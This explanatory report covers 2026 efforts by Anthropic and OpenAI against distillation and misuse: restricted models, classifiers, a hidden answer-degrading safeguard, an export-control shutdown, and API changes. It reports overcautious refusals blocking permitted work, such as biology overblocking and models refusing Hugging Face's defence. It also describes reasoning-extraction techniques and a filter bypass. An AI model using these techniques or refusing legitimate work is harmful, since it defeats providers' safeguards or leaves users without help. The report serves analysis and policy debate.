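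Even a small number of exchanges can have a large effect. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report were 150 times the number of examples that s1 needed. The result depends on the quality of the answers, how the developer filters them and how good the student model already is, none of which a count measures. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also noted that the disclosures do not show how large a role distillation plays in China's wider AI sector.

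Measuring the gain directly would require training two copies of the same model, one with Claude's answers and one without, and comparing their scores. Anthropic said its own research had found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies had collected, but it did not give the scores or say which student models it had used.

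## April to September 2026: models and abilities reserved for approved users

Anthropic's ownership rule and account bans applied to models already on sale. On April 7, 2026, the company announced a model that it did not plan to sell to the public. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI were each offering a leading model to everyone but reserving its most dangerous abilities for approved users. Between April and September, a US government order took one of these models off the market for almost three weeks. Fear of hacking and biological weapons led to most of these restrictions. Distillation was a smaller concern, though it was one reason for the filters on Anthropic's public version.

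### Mythos Preview and its first users

The April model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in a few weeks it found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Because criminals could use such a model to break into software that companies could use it to repair, Anthropic gave it only to organizations it had selected for defensive work, in a program called Project Glasswing.

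Anthropic named eleven outside partners at the launch, all headquartered in the United States: the cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the network-equipment maker Cisco, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, without naming them. Participants shared up to $100 million in free use and would then pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

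More foreign organizations joined on June 2, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. Many worked in power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It again did not name the organizations or the countries, so outsiders could not tell which allies' infrastructure it had left out. The British government had a different kind of access through its AI Security Institute, which tested Anthropic's next models.

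### What say Washington had

In April the American government could influence who was admitted, but neither side had made public any formal veto. Its relations with Anthropic were poor. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But officials also wanted to use Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met White House officials on April 17 as the administration sought wider access. By the end of the month, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

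Anthropic wanted to give access to about 70 more companies, for a total of roughly 120, but the White House told Anthropic it opposed the plan. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributed the opposition to security concerns and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing new members with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

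About five weeks later, Anthropic added twice as many organizations as the White House had objected to, after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with its partners and the government. Officials may have changed their minds, or obtained conditions or changes to the list. The government was seeking access for its own agencies while advising on who else should have it.

### Fable 5, the same model behind filters

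On June 9, Anthropic released the next model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with its limits on cybersecurity work lifted, went to organizations that already had Mythos Preview. Claude Fable 5, which uses the same weights, went on sale to everyone. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 40% of the price of Mythos Preview.

Classifiers checked Fable's traffic for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and signs of distillation. In the apps, when a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the customer saw a notice. In the API, Anthropic blocked flagged requests by default and returned a reason, and developers could either send the request to another model themselves or turn on automatic fallback, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests. A business whose software did not handle refusals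 could therefore have a job stop halfway.

Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback. The share was much higher for some technical work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of ordinary programming and system administration, 20.9% of Fable's attempts hit a refusal and continued on Opus. Mythos 5, the underlying model, scored 88.0% on the test, Fable 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%, so the filters eliminated about 70% of Mythos's lead over Opus. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests bug fixing, Fable scored within half a point of Mythos.

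Biologists were affected most. Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions so that it could release the model sooner. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), the company's Dianne Penn conceded that harmless requests would be caught at first. An update on August 7 cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly for health and educational questions. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to trigger the fallback.

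The distillation filter had a more limited aim, which was to protect only the abilities that Fable had and Opus lacked. Distillers it blocked still received an answer from Opus 4.8 if they were using the app or had turned on automatic fallback, and Opus models were already popular for distillation. In September, Anthropic reported that Zhipu had given up on Fable and switched to weaker models. This is consistent with the filter working, but Fable's price could also have deterred a bulk buyer.

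Anthropic also began keeping all Mythos-class traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people using the model through a cloud company. It wanted to catch attacks spread over many requests that each looked harmless. It promised not to train on the data, but acknowledged that the policy carried "real costs" for it with customers.

### The safeguard that customers could not see

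The launch announcement listed only those three areas. The 319-page system card described a fourth, requests for help developing frontier language models. Anthropic has since rewritten that passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original, which gave as examples software for a model's initial training, systems for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips.

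For these requests Fable would neither refuse nor fall back. It would keep answering, and Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the customer. The system card named three methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for example by adding an instruction the customer can't see.
- A steering vector changes the model's internal calculations. At some point in the network the model holds a list of numbers $h$, and the provider replaces it with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction associated with some behavior and $\alpha$ sets how hard to push.
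- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra parameters, which a provider can switch on for some requests while leaving the main model alone.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect on those few customers could be large. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, about 30% of their requests would get a degraded answer. If they were heavy users and sent 1%, the share would be about 3%.

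Some reporters confused the two kinds of safeguard. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Fable had silently passed these requests to a less capable model, but the original system card explicitly ruled this out. Fable answered the requests itself, with reduced performance, and fallback to Opus came only with the later correction.

### Why researchers objected

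Many researchers accepted that Anthropic could refuse to help its competitors. Its contract already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, called Anthropic's reasons "fully legitimate" even if they were partly commercial. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* found the visible filters frustrating but consistent, and considered the hidden filter the damaging part.

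Researchers can switch to another tool if a model refuses a request, but a hidden reduction in quality can distort their results without their knowledge. Suppose a team has Fable write the code for two training methods and finds that the first works better. If the safeguard triggered only during the second, Anthropic's filter caused the difference, and the team will publish a false conclusion about the methods. Evaluators who test how well a model can do AI research have the same problem, since a low score might reflect the model's ability or the intervention. The problem would be worse for people who study whether models deliberately underperform, because the provider was causing the behavior they were looking for.

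The low overall rate did little to reassure safety researchers, since they work in the field the safeguard targeted. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay posted the day after the launch, reported that almost none of the author's friends in safety research could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and that they were very hesitant to use Fable. Mistakes would also be harder to correct. Anthropic had used customers' complaints about blocked harmless requests to make earlier filters more precise. Because users couldn't tell when the new safeguard was triggered, they couldn't report false alarms, and Anthropic could have widened it later without outsiders noticing.

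### Anthropic's reasons and its reversal

According to the system card, Anthropic imposed the restriction because it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models with weaker safeguards. A spokesperson also cited national security, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies had an advantage in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and that Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries optimize their own.

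Neither reason explains the secrecy, but the essay offered a third that does. Some automated attacks on filters send a request in many slightly different forms and keep whichever versions get through, so each visible block gives the attacker information. If the only sign of a block is a slightly worse answer, the attacker learns much less. But the essay also asked why, if secrecy protects so well, Anthropic had not used it for cybersecurity, where misuse seemed more urgent.

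Anthropic's own explanation had more to do with the launch schedule. It said a visible filter has to withstand probing and so takes longer to get right, whereas a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false alarms. The company gave this account as it withdrew the policy on June 10, the day after the launch, and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, with a reason stated in the API. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quoted its apology: "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic published the revised system card on June 11.

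The change restored openness but made the restriction less precise. In a comment under the essay, one user described being moved to Opus while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper, which is not frontier development. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued for the reverse of Anthropic's policy. He wanted the leading laboratory barred from using its best model for frontier research and everyone else free to use it for that purpose.

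### The order that took Fable away

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the government to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality as they used the models, so it shut both off for everyone.

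Export controls had previously applied to chips and, on paper, to model weights. This order applied to the use of a hosted model, even though its weights did not move. It also covered foreigners in the United States, under the "deemed export" principle that sharing controlled technology with them counts as exporting it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm advised customers to find out which of their foreign employees could access the models, even indirectly through internal tools.

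The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic later learned that it originated with researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's filters. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that such a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

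Anthropic then tried the tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was the accused company and ran these tests itself, but the government did not publish a comparable account of its case. If the results are right, cutting off Fable did almost nothing to limit attackers, since Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could do the same work.

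Access came back in stages, with American organizations first:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | On general sale | Organizations with Mythos Preview |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | Government approves more than 100 US companies and agencies |
| July 1 | On general sale worldwide | A set of US organizations; foreign partners still waiting |

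The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. That finding makes it less clear why the shutdown was needed, although this is Anthropic's account of what the researchers concluded.

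Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models with significant national-security abilities, so that officials could test them and their safeguards before a broad release. It would assign staff to help, supply computing power and report serious bypasses quickly. These commitments were voluntary, but Anthropic had a strong incentive to keep them because its best model had just been switched off. Amodei had earlier refused the administration's requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Bove also noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of another shutdown could hurt the offering.

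### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI set its own limits on its next model, GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating OpenAI had never given a model before. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

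OpenAI's experts tested Astra against a hardened web browser. Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack. When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

OpenAI put Astra on general sale on September 3, but gave its most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of "alpha testers" and planned to extend them through a program for defenders called Daybreak Blue. The testers included the American government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted-access program, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, but OpenAI declined to name the companies. For ordinary customers whose accounts it considered higher risk, OpenAI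 trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests that could serve either defense or attack, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, most obviously defensive security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. The company also expected to interrupt long-running agents and tasks with no evident connection to security. Some of these interruptions would come from a second set of classifiers, which checked for unauthorized actions by the model itself. When they paused a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user might be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task would stop.

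### Judging the customer instead of the question

With trusted access, a provider knows who is asking and for what project, which even a better filter can't determine from the text of a question. This matters because legitimate research can involve dangerous material. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the germ they want to protect people from, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. If 10,000 vaccine researchers and one weapons program send the same question about growing a virus, a filter that checks only the text has to allow all of them or block all of them. Anthropic pointed out that sophisticated attackers know this and disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

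By late 2026 Anthropic had a formal route for both kinds of dual-use work. Life scientists could apply to its Life Sciences Verification Program. In October Anthropic reorganized its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into the tier called Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists Mythos 5.2 at the same price as Fable 5.2, which shares its weights. The restricted version therefore no longer costs more, but customers need approval to use it.

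Some organizations can get approval more easily than others. Glasswing chose members by how many people an attack on them could harm, which favors large companies. There is a good argument for starting with them, because a flaw fixed in Windows or Linux protects everyone who runs it, and the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. But those fixes don't protect a regional hospital's custom software. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. With about 200 members after the June expansion, Glasswing had reached at most one in a thousand of them.

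An independent researcher may have no employer to vouch for the work, and one outside the United States may also depend on US government decisions. Glasswing's overseas partners had met Anthropic's criteria in June, but the government's approval on June 26 covered only American organizations. Researchers outside Anthropic's supported regions can't apply at all. Approval also doesn't guarantee that access will be used properly, since an employee of a trusted company can misuse it and a thief can steal it.

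Organizations that the filters block can use other models. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Forlini reported that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to defend itself, but they refused, so it used an open-weight Chinese model instead. A verification program could have prevented that refusal only if Hugging Face had joined it before the attack.

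## August to November 2026: changes to the API meant to stop copying

Between August and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI changed what ordinary API customers could do with a model's reasoning. Both companies already encrypted the full reasoning traces, but the July campaign against OpenAI had shown that people could still get a model to write them out in readable form. By the companies' own measurements, the changes made this much harder. They also broke some honest customers' software and did little to stop anyone from training on a model's answers.

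### Text that customers hold but cannot read

A language model keeps nothing between requests, so to continue a conversation, the customer's software usually sends back everything so far, including the earlier messages, the list of tools the model may use and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The model also needs its earlier reasoning, or it would have to work out the same things again. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that Claude's API returns this reasoning in "thinking blocks", encrypted so that Claude can read them but the customer can't. The customer's software sends these blocks back with the next message.

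Customers could still edit everything around the block, so a distiller could change the earlier messages to get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. Anthropic called such editing a common and publicly documented technique in distillation campaigns. But honest developers also edit earlier messages, often to shorten long conversations, so Anthropic couldn't treat every edit as a sign of copying.

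### Tying the reasoning to its conversation

Under what Anthropic calls preserved thinking, the API checks that each block of reasoning comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. Software often does such checks with a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if even one character does. If the earlier material doesn't match, the API returns an error. Developers can choose to have the affected blocks removed instead, and Claude then answers without seeing that reasoning. Either way, a distiller can't extract the old reasoning by editing the conversation.

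Suppose a programming assistant is 40 turns into a task, and its software replaces the first 20 turns with a summary to save money. Claude's reasoning from turns 21 to 40 followed from the original text, so it no longer matches what comes before it. If Claude wrote 3,000 tokens of reasoning in each of those turns, the edit makes 60,000 tokens unusable. Redoing all of it would cost $2.40 at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens. Claude might need to redo only some of it, but Anthropic warns that removing reasoning blocks can significantly increase output and recommends doing so only as a stopgap.

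OpenAI made a similar change with GPT-6.2, which it released on November 17. If a customer changes an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report. Shortening a tool's output or changing a setting partway through can have the same effect. The model then has to redo the reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can produce a worse answer.

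Anthropic introduced its check gradually. For Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, the check applies only to API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Anthropic said it started with new accounts because distillation was most concentrated there. This did not affect existing customers, but gave distillers a reason to buy or steal older accounts. With Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic applied the check to every API account, including those on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. An older account can still edit a conversation with Opus 5.5 without triggering the check.

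### Keeping reasoning from other models and accounts

Tying the reasoning to its conversation does not help if a distiller passes the unchanged conversation to a different model. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack by Panfilov and colleagues in which a cheaper model from the same family revealed a stronger model's hidden reasoning word for word. To protect its best model's reasoning, a company therefore had to prevent every model that could decrypt it, including the weakest, from revealing it.

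Anthropic's older models can no longer read the reasoning of its newer ones, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI likewise stopped older models with weaker protections from reading newer models' reasoning.

On Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic also lets Claude read a block only when the request comes from the account that created the block or a linked account. Before this change, a distiller whose account Anthropic had banned could take the saved conversations to a new account and keep extracting. Now, if an unlinked account sends the block, the API drops the reasoning and continues without it. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organization on its own platform, Amazon's cloud or Google's.

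The restriction also protects privacy. Thinking blocks can contain private information, and because they are encrypted, nobody looking over a transcript can see it. Before the restriction, if an employee posted a transcript online to get help with a bug, a stranger with another account could have tried to recover the reasoning inside it.

### Screening requests and answers

A distiller can also ask the model to repeat its reasoning. Anthropic screens for such requests with a two-stage classifier that by October covered its main commercial models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Wallstreetcn reported that the classifier had blocked requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or write it inside particular tags.

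OpenAI trained the model on past successful attacks to recognize and refuse attempts to extract reasoning. One classifier checks the request, and another checks the model's response and the values it passes to outside tools. For example, a model working as an agent might send a search phrase to a customer's database. Someone could try to have the model put its reasoning in that phrase, and a filter that read only the final answer would miss it.

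Ordinary customers also ask models to explain their answers. A student may ask how the model solved an equation, or an accountant why it rejected an invoice. OpenAI said it trained its models to keep answering normal requests for explanations, but it did not publish how often its defenses block legitimate requests. Anthropic said its classifier wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate requests.

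That rate sounds negligible, but distillers' requests may also be rare. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 10,000 come from distillers, and its classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. The flagged requests are then

$$0.9 \times 10{,}000 = 9{,}000 \text{ correct}, \qquad 0.001 \times 9{,}990{,}000 = 9{,}990 \text{ wrong}.$$

More than half of the flagged requests are legitimate. If distillers had sent 100,000 of the 10 million requests, the classifier would have flagged 90,000 of those and 9,900 legitimate ones, so only about a tenth of the flagged requests would have been legitimate. Customers therefore can't work out from the false-positive rate alone how likely it is that a blocked request was an attack.

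False blocks are more noticeable in long tasks. If each request has a 0.1% chance of a false block, independently of the others, an agent that makes 200 requests has an 18% chance of at least one. In practice the errors would probably cluster. Most customers might never see one, but a company whose requests happen to be worded like a distiller's might see them every day.

### Limits, bans and charges for repeat attempts

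The provider can reduce these mistakes by waiting for a second flag before it punishes an account. Suppose every account in the example above sends four requests, about the average in OpenAI's July campaign. There would be 2,500 distillers' accounts and about 2.5 million honest ones. With the same error rates, about 2,490 of the distillers' accounts would receive at least two flags, compared with about 15 of the honest ones. This calculation again assumes independent errors, so it understates the risk of wrongly flagging a customer twice if their software repeats the same innocent request.

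Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack starting. OpenAI looks for connections between accounts and bans them in groups, from several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Resellers can open new accounts, but an account that lasts two hours yields much less data than one that lasts a month.

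Patterns across accounts can also reveal distillation that doesn't target hidden reasoning. In February, Anthropic gave the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anyone might send such a prompt once, but it is much more suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. Anthropic also said that month that it had tightened verification for education, security-research and startup accounts, the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts.

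On September 24, Anthropic resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If blocked requests were free, a distiller could try thousands of slightly different wordings and pay only for those that worked. But at $8 per million input tokens, a million blocked 2,000-token prompts would cost $16,000, which a well-funded developer could afford. The limits and bans therefore probably discourage repeated attempts more than the charge does.

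OpenAI also rewrote its contract terms in its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20. The new rules forbid customers from using OpenAI's models or their output to produce training data, grade answers or select data for building a substitute for those models. They explicitly prohibit attempts to extract reasoning traces that OpenAI encrypts or withholds. They also apply to people who do this for someone else and never train a model themselves, which makes it harder for a data supplier to argue that only its buyer is competing with OpenAI.

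Services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models now need the company's review and approval. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* reported that an app that only uses a model for its own features does not need approval for that use. The rule gives OpenAI grounds to shut down an unapproved reseller without proving that any of its customers were distilling, but it won't help OpenAI find a reseller that poses as another kind of service.

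### What full traces add

These measures are worthwhile only if a student model learns more from full traces than from the summaries customers can already see. Anthropic compared the two using traces from Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, a difference of about 43 bugs.

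This is a large gap for a widely used programming test, but the student trained on summaries still solved more than two-thirds of the problems. How much of that it learned from Claude depends on what it could do before training, which neither score measures. The summaries barely helped if it started at 70%, but supplied most of the improvement if it started at 40%.

OpenAI ran a similar experiment with a model of GPT-6 Astra's class as the teacher. The tasks involved programming and defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student, one on summaries and one on full traces, then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning. It tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws, and on a second security test, SEC-bench Pro. With the largest reasoning allowance, about 520,000 weighted output tokens, the scores in percent were:

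| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 | 6.4 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 | 9.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 | 7.8 |

The student trained on full traces did better on both tests, although further training widened its lead on one and narrowed it on the other. The result reversed when OpenAI allowed the students much less reasoning. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%. A student that has learned to reason at length may run out of tokens before it finishes. OpenAI said it would continue testing with other students and training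 methods.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* uses the experiment mainly to argue that the leakage of traces is a safety issue as well as a commercial one. OpenAI had given the teacher defensive work, but the student trained on full traces became better at exploiting flaws. A developer could copy such skills without copying the training and filters that make the original model refuse dangerous requests.

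Both experiments compared full traces with summaries. Neither measured how much a rival would lose if it could train only on final answers, or if it used the model only as a grader. Both methods remain possible even if the reasoning is perfectly protected.

### How much extraction fell

On October 12, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that, on early evidence, its new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" was 10 to 100 times lower than before. The figure therefore measures hidden reasoning, and distillers can still collect answers. 日本時事新聞 also described the reduction as applying to Anthropic's own platform, which would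 exclude the cloud providers that resell Claude.

The two ends of the range would leave distillers with very different amounts of data. If they had been extracting a billion reasoning tokens a month, a 90% reduction would leave them with 100 million, or 10,000 traces of 10,000 tokens each. A 99% reduction would leave 1,000 such traces, about as many as the s1 model was trained on in 2025. Any such measurement also depends on recognizing the distillers. If some of them switched to a method that Anthropic couldn't detect, the measured total would fall even if they copied just as much.

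OpenAI reported a controlled test instead. It had six AI models act as attackers, adapting their methods to the target's responses, and gave them only information that an outside customer could see. Their average success rates were:

| What the attackers tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original defenses | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
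| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OpenAI launched all the attacks in this test itself, so it could not miss any. But both the model and the defenses changed between the two columns, so the numbers do not show how much each contributed. Human attackers with a strong incentive might also think of methods that the six models did not. OpenAI has begun adding some of the improved defenses to GPT-6 Astra.

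The figures still show roughly how much harder extraction has become. To obtain 1,000 traces, a distiller would need about 1,850 attempts at a 54% success rate and 500,000 at 0.2%. If the provider banned each account after four attempts, the distiller would need fewer than 500 accounts at the 54% rate, about 28,000 at 0.9% (the rate for reasoning about the current question), and 125,000 at 0.2%. The resellers described in Anthropic's reports had access to tens of thousands of accounts, so extraction on this scale is not impossible, but it would be expensive and hard to hide.

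### What copiers can still learn from summaries

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Oxford and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen questioned whether hiding the full traces matters as much as the companies' experiments suggest. Earlier studies, including one by Anthropic in August, had tested student models immediately after distillation. They argued that a serious competitor would then use reinforcement learning, because combining the two methods worked better in the researchers' tests than either alone. The distilled examples help a student occasionally find a correct solution, and reinforcement learning then makes it do so more reliably.

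A copier can therefore use a trace that contains mistakes or leaves out steps, if it gives the student model a rough idea of how to approach a problem. The researchers used a weak open-weight model to turn summaries and final answers into approximate traces, then trained a student on them. They compared this student with one trained on the original traces. In the first experiment, both the teacher and the student were open-weight models, so the original traces were available for comparison.

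Immediately after distillation, the student trained on the reconstructed traces did worse on two difficult sets of mathematics problems, but after reinforcement learning there was essentially no difference. On an easier set, training on reconstructed traces sometimes made the student lose more of what it had previously learned.

The team repeated the experiment with two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, using their normal summaries and answers. It obtained the full traces for comparison through a version of the attack by Panfilov and colleagues. The results after reinforcement learning were again similar. The team also tested a Gemini model but had no full traces to compare, because Google had already fixed the weakness the attack relied on. It disclosed its findings to all three companies before publishing.

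OpenAI's experiment seems to contradict this, since full traces kept their advantage after reinforcement learning. Differences in how the experiments were run may explain the conflict. OpenAI used only a light round of reinforcement learning and trained its student on the summaries without first expanding them into approximate traces. It also tested security work, where a solution may depend on many exact commands. The academic experiments covered only mathematics and used students of up to three billion parameters, far smaller than the models a company would train. The limit they found on hiding traces may apply mainly to short problems with checkable answers. OpenAI may also have overestimated how well summaries protect against a distiller who processes them more carefully. Both explanations could be true, and nobody has yet run the two methods on the same large student.

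The researchers also tested antidistillation sampling, the 2025 method for spoiling traces, at three strengths. These reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. Reinforcement learning almost completely removed the harm to the student at the first two strengths. The harm persisted at the third, but a provider would be very unlikely to accept an 86% loss in performance to protect its model.

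Ma, Yeoh and colleagues took a related approach in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. They rewrote the teacher's traces after it had produced them, both to make the traces less useful for training and to leave a watermark, a hidden pattern that a student would learn and a provider could later look for in a suspected copy. A watermark would not prevent distillation, but it could supply the kind of public evidence that Anthropic's and OpenAI's accusations have mostly lacked. It would have to survive paraphrasing and further training, and the Oxford and Tübingen team noted that rephrasing often destroys subtle patterns in text.

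More generally, a customer who asks for a proof needs the same steps that a distiller wants to train on, so removing them would hurt both. The Oxford and Tübingen team therefore thought it more promising to look for suspicious patterns across large groups of requests, although real-time detection is difficult when a distiller spreads its requests over many accounts. They also considered it reasonable to restrict a few dangerous subjects, as Anthropic did with Fable's cybersecurity filters.

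### Costs for honest customers

In February, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that would not degrade "the experience for legitimate customers". By October it had acknowledged that preserved thinking had required some developers to update their software. The most common reason was probably compaction, in which a program replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. Programs that insert reminders into earlier instructions or change the available tools partway through a task can also run into errors.

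Anthropic offers replacements for these techniques. Its compaction feature summarizes older turns while keeping recent ones word for word, and another feature lets developers add or remove tools without editing earlier messages. Both were still in beta, and customers using Claude through another company's cloud had to check whether the features were available there. OpenAI similarly advises developers to add to a conversation rather than rewrite it, and its compaction feature preserves the reasoning that follows. People who use Claude's own apps don't have to change anything.

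Under the new arrangement, the API can reuse work it has already done when earlier messages stay the same, so customers pay less and wait less. But developers who had built their own system for managing long conversations, perhaps one that worked with several companies' models, now depend more on each provider's tools. That makes it harder to switch providers, whether or not the companies intended it.

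When a provider charges for blocked requests, customers sometimes pay for its mistakes. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* pointed out that a legitimate customer could be billed without getting a response. At the full input price of $8 per million tokens, a blocked request with a 100,000-token prompt would cost 80 cents. The 9,990 false alarms in the earlier example would then cost honest customers about $8,000. That is a small amount across 10 million requests, but it is an odd thing to charge for. Anthropic says it charges only where false alarms are very rare. It could also refund customers who turn out to be innocent, though distillers would presumably ask for refunds too.

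O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objected that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them when an agent works on its own for a long time. If an agent told to clean up old files starts reasoning about deleting another team's folder, someone who can see that reasoning might stop it before it acts. O'Shei conceded that reasoning traces are not always reliable, but argued that they are often the first sign of trouble.

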